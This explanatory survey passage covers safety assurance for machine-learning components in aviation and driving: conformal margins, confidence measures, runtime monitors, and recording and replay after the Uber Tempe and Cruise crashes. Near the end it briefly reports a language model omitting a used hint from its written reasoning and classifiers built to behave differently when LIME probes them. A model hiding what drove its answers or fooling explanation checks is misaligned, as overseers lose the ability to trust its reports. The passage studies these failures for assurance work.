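Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a guaranteed margin around a model's output. Suppose an engineer has 999 labelled runway images that a runway detector was not trained on. For each image, the engineer records how many pixels the detector's box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole runway. This number is the image's score, and a higher score means a worse box.

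If the data is exchangeable, a new image is equally likely to have the lowest score of all 1,000 images, the second lowest, or any other position. The chance that it is among the lowest 950 is therefore 95%, and in that case its score is no higher than the 950th smallest of the 999 recorded scores. If that score is 12 pixels, the system adds 12 pixels to every side of each new box, and at least 95% of the enlarged boxes will contain the whole runway on average. For n labelled cases and an error target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

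k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The same method works with labels. The system returns every label whose score is below the threshold, so the result may be "runway" alone or "runway or taxiway". A longer list means the model cannot reliably distinguish between the labels on it.

The guarantee requires no assumption about how the model works or how its errors are distributed. But the 95% is an average over all images and is not guaranteed for each kind of image. If 10% of images are foggy, the enlarged boxes could contain the runway in 99% of clear images and only 59% of foggy ones and still meet the target. If half of the images later become foggy, the overall rate falls to 79%, because the new images are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. As with tests for shift, the images should come from many different landings.

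Strict targets also need a lot of data. The formula gives a usable answer only if k is no larger than n, so 999 images cannot support an error target below one in 1,000. A target of one in a million would need at least 999,999 labelled images.

### Guaranteed margins for runway boxes

A detector's usual confidence score is of limited help in landing an aircraft, because it mostly reflects whether a runway is present and what kind of object is in the box. The later steps look for the runway's corners inside the box, so a useful score would also reflect whether the box contains the whole runway.

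Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to two runway detectors in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. They calculated a separate margin for each of the four sides and accepted an overall error rate of 30%. To be sure of meeting this target, they divided it equally, allowing 7.5% for each side. With 999 labelled images, they would use the 925th smallest score for each side.

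The two detectors had average precision scores of 97 and 98 out of 100 by the ordinary standard, which requires only a large enough overlap with the true box. When the researchers counted a box as correct only if it also contained the whole runway, the scores fell to about 1. Enlarging the boxes raised these stricter scores to between 53 and 57 and lowered the ordinary scores by at most about four points. The sides moved outwards by 7 to 12 pixels on average, depending on the detector and the method of enlargement.

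Between 73.9% and 77.1% of the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway, compared with the target of 70%. Zouzou and colleagues attribute the excess to dividing the error rate among the sides, which makes the margins wider than necessary. The experiment supports the method, but an error rate of 30% would be far too high for a system that steers an aircraft. A lower rate needs larger boxes, which contain more background and leave less detail for finding the corners. Enlarging the boxes also doesn't help when the detector draws no box.

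*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) measures uncertainty later in the process. Its network estimates the position of points on the runway and the likely error in each. The system then uses a method from satellite navigation to check whether the points are consistent. For example, four corners provide eight coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the two spare coordinates can reveal contradictions. A mismatch of three pixels suggests a fault if the likely error is half a pixel, but not if it is five pixels. The check therefore depends on calibration, because an overconfident network would trigger false alarms and an underconfident one would hide real faults.

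### Confidence in language models

The language models of 2025 and 2026 offer three main sources of confidence in an answer. One is a percentage that the user asks the model to state along with its answer. The model generates this percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, so engineers have to compare it with the model's accuracy on questions like those the system will receive. If 200 answers come with a stated confidence of 90% and 150 of them are right, the system should treat "90%" as 75% for such questions.

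Engineers can also measure confidence from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, if the provider makes them available. These probabilities depend on wording as well as content. A model might answer "Canberra" with a probability of 40%, "It is Canberra" with 30% and "Sydney" with 30%. Its confidence in Canberra is then 70%, although neither wording has more than 40%. If a model writes out its reasoning first and concludes that the answer is Sydney, the probability of the token "Sydney" can be close to 100%, however weak the reasoning was.

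Repeated sampling avoids some of these problems. The system asks the same question ten times, groups answers that mean the same thing and counts the largest group. If eight answers agree, the measured confidence is 80%. This takes ten times as much compute as one answer and mainly detects errors that vary from run to run. A misconception learned in training can produce the same wrong answer all ten times. Asking a different model is only a limited check, because models from different companies share many of their errors.

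In a long task, high confidence in every step can still leave a substantial chance that the final result is wrong. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 82%.

### Choosing when to hand over

In selective prediction, a system uses an output only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise uses a fallback. Guo and colleagues suggest that a car should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector has low confidence, and that a diagnosis system should pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

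Dario and colleagues measure the effect of such decisions in three ways, each as a share of all inputs. The safety gain is the share on which the system rejects a wrong output, the residual hazard is the share on which it accepts a wrong output, and the availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct output. The table applies these measures to a hypothetical, well-calibrated model that makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs.

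| Threshold | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 90% | 4% | 1% | 16% |
| 99% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 45.4% |

Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% prevents another 60 errors but discards another 2,940 correct outputs. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what errors and handovers cost. If the confidence is calibrated, the system should accept an output when

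1 − confidence < cost of a handover / cost of an error

If an error is 100 times as bad as a handover, the confidence threshold is 99%, and if it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 90%. If the model is overconfident, and outputs with 99% confidence are right only 95% of the time, they cause five times as many errors as the engineer planned for. The engineer can avoid relying on calibration by trying several thresholds on labelled data and choosing the one that leads to the least total harm from errors and handovers, but that choice may also be wrong after the data shifts.

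Developers often choose a threshold for a different purpose. Dario and colleagues' runway detector kept only boxes with a confidence of at least 69.5%. Developers commonly set such a cutoff by giving false boxes and missed runways equal weight. For an automatic landing system, a false box could be much worse than a missed runway if the aircraft can safely abandon the landing, or much less serious if a monitor would catch the false box.

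### Whether the open challenge has been met

Engineers can largely measure confidence in a single output when the system stays in the conditions they tested. Temperature scaling improves confidence estimates with little computation, and ensembles improve them further. Conformal prediction can support a precise claim, such as that at least 95% of bounding boxes contain the whole runway on clear-daylight approaches like those in the calibration data. An assurance case can use that claim if the rest of the system can tolerate up to 5% of boxes missing part of the runway.

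Measuring confidence is still an unsolved problem for a single output in unfamiliar conditions, where a safety-critical system most needs a reliable warning. Foundation models and ensembles have made confidence more reliable in those conditions, but no method can guarantee its reliability without an assumption about how the conditions have changed. A system can reasonably reject an output because its confidence is low, but it needs more than high confidence to accept one. For the runway detector, engineers should measure calibration separately in fog, in low sun and at dusk, and the aircraft should disregard high confidence in any condition where they have not measured it.

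## Checking each input and the operating conditions, from 2018

A model's high confidence means little in conditions where nobody has checked how reliable that confidence is, so a system also needs to recognise those conditions. It can compare its surroundings, position and sensor state with written limits, and each input with the training data. These checks give a result for a single image in time to discard its output, unlike tests on whole streams of data.

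### Limits written as rules

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried such limits in flight. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera system for air taxis. The aircraft abandons its landing if a neural network detects anyone on the landing pad. The trial used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. The researchers set one group of limits for the aircraft and a stricter group for the network.

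| Condition | Limit for the aircraft | Limit for the network | Why it matters to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0–100 m | 20–50 m | People look smaller from higher up |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s | Fast flight can blur the image |
| Camera tilt | Up to 45° | Up to 10° | Tilt changes the visible shape of a person |
| Place | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | The background stays plain and familiar |

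They chose the network's limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. During flight, a monitor compared the current values with the limits. A safety switch treated the network's results as trustworthy only if the values were within the limits and the image passed a separate check.

Even a simple rule needs accurate data. The drone's satellite receiver gave its height above an idealised model of the Earth's shape, so the monitor had to subtract the terrain height given by a map. An error in the map would shift the limit without anyone noticing. Limits can also depend on one another, as EASA's definition of an operational design domain allows. For example, a runway detector might work at dusk from one kilometre away but need full daylight from six.

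The drone made twelve flights and recorded 6,993 images. On some flights the researchers deliberately broke the limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. On the last flight they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. They concluded that monitoring the operating conditions can support performance and safety. An earlier DLR paper, *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023), reached the same conclusion. The trial shows that a small aircraft can run these checks during flight. It is weaker evidence of how much safer the checks would make an air taxi, because all the flights were over one airfield. The network and its monitors also shared a computer, so one fault could have disabled both.

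NASA researchers He and Schumann have applied similar limits on the ground. They combine a monitor with a neural network that uses a camera to keep an uncrewed aircraft on the centreline of a runway. According to Torens and colleagues, the monitor has fixed limits for factors such as image fuzziness and dirt, and can switch to a different network or a conventional controller.

A warning is more useful if it comes before the system leaves its operating limits. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a way to train monitors that predict such an exit from a series of recent observations. For an airliner approaching a fog bank at 70 metres per second, ten seconds of warning would leave 700 metres to hand over to a fallback.

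### Sensor health and minimum equipment lists

Sensors can fail in ways that a check on a single image will miss. If a camera freezes, it may keep sending a sharp, well-lit picture of the runway. The system can detect this by checking that the time stamps advance and that successive frames differ. If the camera's mount slips by one degree, a runway three kilometres away appears about 52 metres from its true position, although every image looks normal. Detecting the slip requires comparing the camera's output with another instrument's. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists sensor drift and out-of-date estimates among the faults that can undermine the assumptions behind an action.

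Ashmore and colleagues recommend collecting health information from every subsystem that supplies the model's inputs, and responding to it. For critical applications they also suggest a minimum equipment list, a term from aviation. The list covers the equipment that must be present and working for the system to be safe to use. For the runway detector, it might include the camera, the lens, the onboard computer and a second source of position.

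Such a list also protects the model from changes elsewhere in the system. Suppose a mechanic replaces a broken camera with a newer one that has a wider lens. The new camera works and reports no fault, but the runway now covers fewer pixels than it did in the training images. If the list names the old camera and lens, the detector stays off until engineers have tested it with the new ones.

### Boxes around the training data

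Rules cover only the conditions that somebody thought to write down, but the training data can reveal others. Ashmore and colleagues point to a method from 2018 that checks whether each new input falls inside a box around the training data. Engineers record the lowest and highest training values of each feature, and an input is outside the box if any feature is outside its recorded range. The check needs at most 2d comparisons for d features, so it can run on a very modest computer.

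Suppose engineers describe each training image of a runway by its distance, from 280 to 6,000 metres, and its average brightness, from 0.3 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. These ranges form a rectangle. A new image from 3,000 metres with a brightness of 0.9 falls outside it. A second image, from 5,500 metres with a brightness of 0.35, falls inside, but all the dim training images may have come from short distances. So the method also searches for large empty boxes within the data. It starts from a random point and expands a box until training examples block it on every side. If no training images come from beyond 4,000 metres with a brightness below 0.5, the system can treat the second image as unfamiliar.

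The method works badly on raw pixels. Across thousands of images, almost every pixel has been both dark and bright, so the box would contain nearly any picture, even one very different from the training images. Torens and colleagues instead reduce each image to four measures: brightness, colour saturation, the variety of its grey levels and the number of edges. They reject images with values that were rare in training. They also use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the measures vary together. If bright training images usually have many edges, this distance can flag a bright image with few edges, even though each value is normal on its own.

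### Boxes inside the network

A kitchen can have the same brightness and number of edges as a runway, so checking those properties may not distinguish the two. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, checked the content of an image by drawing boxes around the values inside the network. They assumed that inputs with the same label produce similar values in the layers close to the output.

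Their example has two labels, which could be "runway" and "taxiway", and a layer that produces two numbers for each input. The four training examples of a runway give (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the runway box extends from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first number and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The taxiway box extends from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. If the network labels a new image "runway" and the layer gives (0.45, 0.50), the monitor accepts the label. For the same label, it rejects (0.20, 0.40), which is in neither box, and (0.02, 0.30), which is in the taxiway box.

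Real layers produce many more numbers, and the method usually needs several boxes for each label. If runways seen from near and far form two separate groups, a single box around both would include the empty space between them. The monitor can also check several layers and accept an output only if the check passes at every layer.

Boxes are crude shapes, but checking them is fast. On a laptop, the monitor checked 10,000 images of handwritten digits in about two seconds. Tighter shapes called octagons took 121 seconds on one layer, and they detected less and raised more false alarms than boxes on four layers. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also uses boxes instead of more complex shapes, partly because they need little memory to store and little computation to build and check.

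An input that falls outside the boxes for its label differs from every example used to build them, but the output may still be wrong when the input falls inside. Engineers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms, but larger boxes also let more errors through. In one test with digits, enlarging them by about 9% was enough to remove every false alarm. Finding that figure required labelled test data, and another set of images could need a different figure.

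### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Henzinger and colleagues tested whether their monitor could recognise objects that the network had never learned to name. This is a form of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should be judged on a different task, which is to reject the model's wrong outputs. They call an input out-of-model-scope (OMS) if this particular model gets it wrong, whether or not it resembles the training data. In their notation, the scope of a model f is

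scope of f = all inputs x for which f(x) is the correct answer

A monitor that checks only whether an image is unfamiliar can reject images the model labelled correctly, and it will miss any errors the model makes on familiar ones.

Unfamiliar inputs are also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. No step clearly marks where the images become out-of-distribution. Whether an output is right is much clearer, and developers with labelled test data can easily check it.

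To find out how much the difference matters, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejected every image from an unfamiliar set and accepted every image from the familiar one. They ran it on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, with two networks each. Even when the unfamiliar images showed objects outside the network's classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more when the images were distorted or an attacker had altered them.

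These percentages depend on how many unfamiliar images are in the test. Suppose a network gets 6.3% of familiar images wrong, as the one above did, and all unfamiliar images wrong. With 1,000 images of each kind, it makes 1,063 errors, and a perfect OOD detector misses the 63 on familiar images, or 6% of the total. With only 100 unfamiliar images for every 1,000 familiar ones, the detector still misses 63 errors, but these are now 39% of the total. A deployed system should meet a much smaller proportion of unfamiliar inputs than a benchmark contains, so a good benchmark result can greatly overstate the protection the detector provides.

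The researchers also compared six real monitors, and the ranking changed with the task. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not have the same advantage in detecting unfamiliar images. An engineer who chose a monitor by its OOD score could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

Following their argument, the researchers improved box monitors slightly by building the boxes only from training images that the network had classified correctly. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Such images often produce unusual values inside the network, so including them makes the boxes much larger. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct barely changed. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitor thresholds, also counts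 a monitor as good only if it rejects wrong outputs and accepts right ones.

### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues, three of whom helped make that argument, keep OOD monitoring. They divide monitors into three kinds by what each examines.

| Monitor | What it examines | What it is meant to catch | Example for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Operating conditions, often from other sensors | Use outside the stated limits | The aircraft is too far to one side |
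| OOD | The input, before the model processes it | Inputs unlike the training data | The image is unusually dark |
| OMS | The model's internal values or its output | Signs that the model has made an error | The internal values are outside the boxes |

Researchers usually describe boxes around a network's internal values as OOD detectors, but in this scheme they are OMS monitors. This is because an engineer who sees strange internal values can't tell whether the image was unusual or the network made an error on an ordinary one. Confidence thresholds, ensembles and simple rules about the size or movement of a bounding box are OMS monitors too.

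One reason to keep a separate OOD monitor is that it does not rely on the model it protects. Noise that confuses the detector can also distort the internal values that an OMS monitor reads, but a separate program can still measure the brightness of the image. An OOD monitor can also reject inputs from conditions for which developers have no labelled data. They cannot measure how often the model or its OMS monitor fails in those conditions, so rejecting the input may be the only choice an engineer can defend.

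### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds on the small runway detector described earlier. Its training images came from a public dataset in which about 36% of the 12,212 synthetic training images were outside the stated approach geometry. The researchers removed these before training so that the detector learned only from the conditions it was meant for.

The ODD monitor checked three numbers for the aircraft's position relative to the runway and three for its roll, pitch and yaw. For example, the aircraft had to be between about 150 metres and 5.6 kilometres from the runway and no more than four degrees to either side. The monitor could not check for fog or rain because the dataset had no weather information. The researchers suggest getting the position from a sensor like GPS, but an aircraft that uses the detector because satellite navigation has failed would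 need another source.

The OOD monitor used the four image measures from the drone trial and rejected an image if any of them was extreme. The OMS monitor drew boxes around values from the network's last layer, using only correct detections. The ODD and OOD checks ran before the detector, and the OMS check ran after it.

The experiment used the measures introduced with confidence thresholds: safety gain (errors caught), residual hazard (errors missed) and availability cost (correct results rejected). Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate without monitors. The table's last two columns are derived from the published figures.

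| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejections that were errors | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

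The three monitors' combined safety gain was not far below the sum of their separate gains, so they caught mostly different errors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another.

However, the three monitors together rejected 40.8% of all images, and fewer than a quarter of those rejections were errors. Among the images they accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%, so an aircraft that relied on an accepted box would be only slightly safer than one with no monitors. Discarding 40.8% of images at random would have caught errors in about 8.2% of all images, compared with 9.7% for the monitors. Most of the safety gain therefore came from using the detector less often.

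The OMS monitor did best on these ordinary images, catching almost as many errors as either of the others with less than half the availability cost. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught more errors but did not make accepted results more reliable.

The figures somewhat understate the ODD monitor's performance. About a fifth of the test images were outside the approach geometry, and the monitor is right to reject those even when the detector finds the runway. An aircraft on a normal approach should also be outside the geometry less often than these test images were. But the other two monitors do not look much better on the remaining images. They rejected a further 20.3% of all images, and the detector had made an error on only a quarter of those.

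### Fog, blur and noise

The results were very different when the researchers distorted the test images. Their ODD monitor could not detect the distortions because the recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same. The table shows the OOD and OMS monitors working separately, and every figure is a share of all images.

| Distortion | Errors without monitors | Errors caught by OOD | Correct results rejected by OOD | Errors caught by OMS | Correct results rejected by OMS |
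|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The OOD monitor caught every error under medium defocus blur and heavy noise, but only because it rejected every image. Rejecting everything is clearly right under heavy noise, where the detector was wrong on more than 80% of images. Under light noise, the detector was still right on 68% of images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues consider this many rejections acceptable because such distortions are fairly rare. That is reasonable for a temporary fault, but if a camera became slightly noisy with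 age, the monitor could reject nearly all of its images until someone replaced it.

Fog is a special case because the detector's stated conditions exclude it. The ODD monitor had no weather data and could not check for fog, so the OOD monitor was in effect enforcing that limit. It did this well in heavy fog but missed most of the errors in light fog.

The OOD monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors under medium frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass. It rejected 19.4% of these images, about the same as the 19.1% it rejected without distortion. The blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate but apparently changed the four image measures very little. An assurance case could therefore claim that this monitor detects particular distortions at particular strengths, but not that it detects unfamiliar images in general.

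The OMS monitor failed under noise. At the heaviest level, it rejected 46% of the detector's correct results and only 6% of its wrong ones, so a rejection was a sign that the detector was probably right. A likely reason is that the monitor examines the internal values behind each box, and noise often made the detector miss the runway completely, leaving the monitor nothing to examine. This supports the argument for an OOD monitor that works without the model, although such a monitor can fail too, as it did with the frosted blur.

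### Looking for runway features inside the network

Newer monitors are designed to identify what a model's internal values mean. In its guidance, EASA asks developers to monitor a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) addresses the internal representation, using a network that locates the four corners of a runway.

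The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers used dictionary learning to find 512 recurring patterns, called atoms, in these numbers, so that a combination of eight atoms can approximately describe any patch. Some atoms respond to the edges or threshold markings of a runway, and others to the look of a particular simulator or satellite map.

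The researchers compared how often each atom was active in images from four sources, then classed the half with the steadiest rates as content and the rest as style. By their measure, an average of 82% of the network's reliance was on content atoms. This suggests that the network mostly uses the runway itself, but doesn't show that its answers are accurate. A second network, trained from scratch, had nearly the same share (80%) but a typical error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first.

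The monitor checks which atoms are active in a summary of the image and calculates a probability that the network has found what it needs:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + sum of the weights of the active atoms)))

The researchers required b to be zero or negative and every weight to be zero or positive. The monitor therefore treats an image as untrusted by default, and each atom it finds can only increase the level of trust. For example, if b is −3 and each relevant atom has a weight of 2, the probability is 5% with no active atoms, 27% with one and 95% with three. An engineer can read the list of atoms to see why the monitor rejected an image, which is much harder with boxes around hundreds of unnamed numbers.

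In one version, the monitor needed only 34 of the 512 atoms. Given one image with a runway and one without, the monitor assigned the higher probability to the one with the runway about 96% of the time. This is much easier than catching the network's mistakes, because each image without a runway was a section of a larger picture chosen so that all four of the runway's corners were outside it, and no network could have located them. Valentin and colleagues call their method out-of-model-scope monitoring, but they did not test it on images where a runway was visible and the network misplaced its corners. Those errors matter most for landing, since the researchers note that a corner more than two pixels out can make the aircraft's estimated position wrong by hundreds of metres.

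## Recording and explaining behaviour for accident investigation, from 2018

Monitors will miss some errors, and some of those errors will lead to accidents. Investigators then have to find out what the model did, and whether every other copy in the fleet could do the same. After an accident involving the runway detector, they would want to know:

- which images the detector received, and when;
- which version was running, with which settings, and what it had stored from earlier images;
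- which box it drew, and with what confidence;
- what the aircraft did with the box, including whether a monitor rejected it;
- what the pilots saw on their displays, and how they responded.

Ashmore and colleagues set a lower minimum, which is that engineers should record the model's inputs and, if its internal state changes during operation, that state. A detector that treats each image separately has no changing state, so its inputs and version should be enough to recalculate its boxes. A detector that tracks the runway from one image to the next also needs its state recorded, because it could draw different boxes on the same image depending on the earlier images.

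The survey also predicts that systems will have to record data continually, in a form that survives a crash and resists accidental or deliberate changes. One way to reveal changes is to store each block of data with a checksum that also covers the previous block's checksum. Anyone who alters a block then has to recalculate every checksum from that block onward, and the latest one will no longer match a copy kept elsewhere.

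### How much data to keep

Suppose each colour image from the aircraft's camera is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with three bytes per pixel. One image takes 6.2 megabytes and, at ten images a second, an hour takes 224 gigabytes. Airliners' flight data recorders keep at least the last 25 hours, which would mean 5.6 terabytes of images. Ordinary video compression, at 8 megabits per second, would reduce an hour to 3.6 gigabytes, but it discards fine detail, so the detector might draw a different box on the compressed image. The boxes themselves, at 100 bytes each, take only 3.6 megabytes an hour.

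Recording images only while the detector is in use reduces the amount of data to store. An approach from 6,000 to 280 metres takes about 82 seconds at 70 metres per second, so its uncompressed images would fill about 5 gigabytes. A self-driving car usually has several cameras and uses them for the whole journey, so its designers often have to discard most of the data.

A common solution is a rolling buffer, which continually overwrites its oldest data and saves its contents only when triggered, for example by an impact. A buffer that saves 30 seconds before the trigger and 10 seconds after it would need 2.5 gigabytes per event for the runway camera. However, 30 seconds covers only the last 2.1 kilometres of flight. If a wrong box at 5 kilometres put the aircraft off course, the buffer would have overwritten the record of that error.

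### What a trigger can miss

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined Uber's recordings and those from the original Volvo equipment.

The Volvo's airbag module treated a drop of 7 miles per hour within a second as a sudden deceleration. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before the impact and 37 miles per hour 0.7 seconds after it. Because a person is much lighter than a car, even a fatal collision may barely slow the car, so a recorder that relied on this threshold alone could miss such a collision.

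The Volvo's control modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data. The module for its driver-assistance functions recorded nothing about those functions, because Uber's system had switched them off. Uber's recordings covered the whole trip and included video of the operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and phone records showed that the operator's phone was streaming a television show. A 15-second buffer would have captured only the last glance, and the operator's habit of looking down mattered to the NTSB's conclusions. In them, the NTSB criticised Uber for rarely checking such recordings.

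Recorders triggered by impact also miss near-accidents. If the runway detector mistakes a taxiway for the runway and the pilots abandon the landing, there is no impact to trigger a recording, yet the same error could later cause a crash. Designers can add triggers for human takeovers, rejected outputs and disagreements between sensors. They can also save a small random sample of ordinary operation, so that investigators can check whether something that seemed unusual before an accident, such as a brief loss of tracking, is also common on uneventful trips.

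### How the log explained the Tempe crash

Uber's system recorded how it classified each object and where it expected the object to go. The table shows part of this log for the woman with the bicycle.

| Seconds before impact | System's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
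| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it never identified her steady movement across the road. By the time it detected the danger, avoiding her would have required harder braking than its design allowed. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent unnecessary emergency stops. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

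Video alone would have shown a woman crossing the road and a car that failed to stop, but not why it failed. It could also have misled investigators about the operator. The woman first appears on the forward video about two seconds before the impact, but when NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night, they found visibility considerably better than it appeared in the video.

The investigators could also partly check Uber's data against Volvo's, because much of the Volvo data covered the same events. The two sources agreed about how the car had moved. Uber treated recording as necessary for operation. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a fault in data recording could make the self-driving system disengage and return control to the operator. A minimum equipment list could likewise include the recorder.

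### Replaying the accident

Uber gave the investigators a playback of the sensor data and the car's movements. In a full replay, engineers also rerun the model. They load the version that was in use, restore its internal state and give it the recorded inputs in the original order. If the model reproduces the recorded outputs, they can change one thing at a time. For the runway detector, they might remove a reflection from the image or try a newer version of the model.

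Showing that a correction would have changed the outcome is harder, because recorded images show only what the camera saw on the path the aircraft took. If a corrected box would have made the aircraft turn, engineers need a simulator to produce the later images. Volvo used simulation to estimate what its emergency braking would have done in Tempe if Uber had left it on. In 20 simulations that varied how the woman walked, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Those results assume that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so they are better evidence that the braking could have helped than of how often it would have helped.

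Replay is less reliable when a model can give different outputs for the same input. If a language model samples its words at random, the log should include the random seed as well as the text. Small differences in rounding can also change an output. In a car with several sensors, the result may depend on which sensor's message arrived first, so the log should record precise arrival times. The operator also has to keep old versions of the model and its software for as long as it keeps the records.

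If engineers cannot reproduce an output exactly, they can replay the input many times and count how often the error appears. Suppose it never appears in n replays. An error with probability p would stay hidden in all of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n replays produce no error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3 / n. So after 1,000 such replays, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. In a fleet that handles a million such inputs a year, a rate just under that bound could still mean thousands of errors.

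### Explaining a single output

The Tempe investigators could follow the system's classifications because it produced them as an intermediate step. A network that turns an image directly into a bounding box has no comparable steps to record. One of the survey's twelve methods, explaining an individual output, is meant to compensate for this.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced an early example, LIME, in 2016. LIME divides an image into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original:

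score ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Each z is 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and each w estimates how much that patch adds to the score. Suppose the runway detector puts a box on a wet taxiway with a score of 0.90. Hiding the grass lowers the score to 0.85, but hiding a bright reflection lowers it to 0.30. The reflection would get a weight of about 0.6 and the grass about 0.05, so investigators would suspect the reflection first.

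Such explanations can be convincing and wrong. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods that highlight the pixels a network supposedly relied on. When they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, some methods still highlighted almost the same pixels, so their pictures could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

LIME has a different weakness, because it tests the model on altered inputs, such as images with grey patches, that look unlike anything the model normally receives. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this by building classifiers that made decisions by race on real records but used an irrelevant feature on the artificial records that LIME creates. LIME's explanations then pointed to the irrelevant feature. An investigator can't always assume that a model's developer is honest, and even an ordinary model may behave strangely on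 greyed-out images.

Language models can also explain their own behaviour, but these explanations have similar problems. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time.

Explanations are therefore useful to an investigation mainly as leads. If LIME highlights a reflection, engineers can edit it out realistically, rerun the model on the edited image and see whether the box moves. They can then look for similar reflections in other landings. The results of those tests could support a finding, but the LIME weights alone would be weak evidence.

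### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi began to move again 1.83 seconds after the impact and made its final stop at 8.8 seconds. Within seconds of the impact, it sent remote staff a three-second video of the collision. The video was a sensible way to alert them quickly, but it was too short to show all of the dragging.

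The taxi's software mistook the collision for an impact from the side. It briefly detected the woman's legs afterwards but neither classified nor tracked them, although they were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. Investigators could see what the software had missed because the taxi had saved camera images. A record containing only the list of recognised objects would have repeated the software's mistake.

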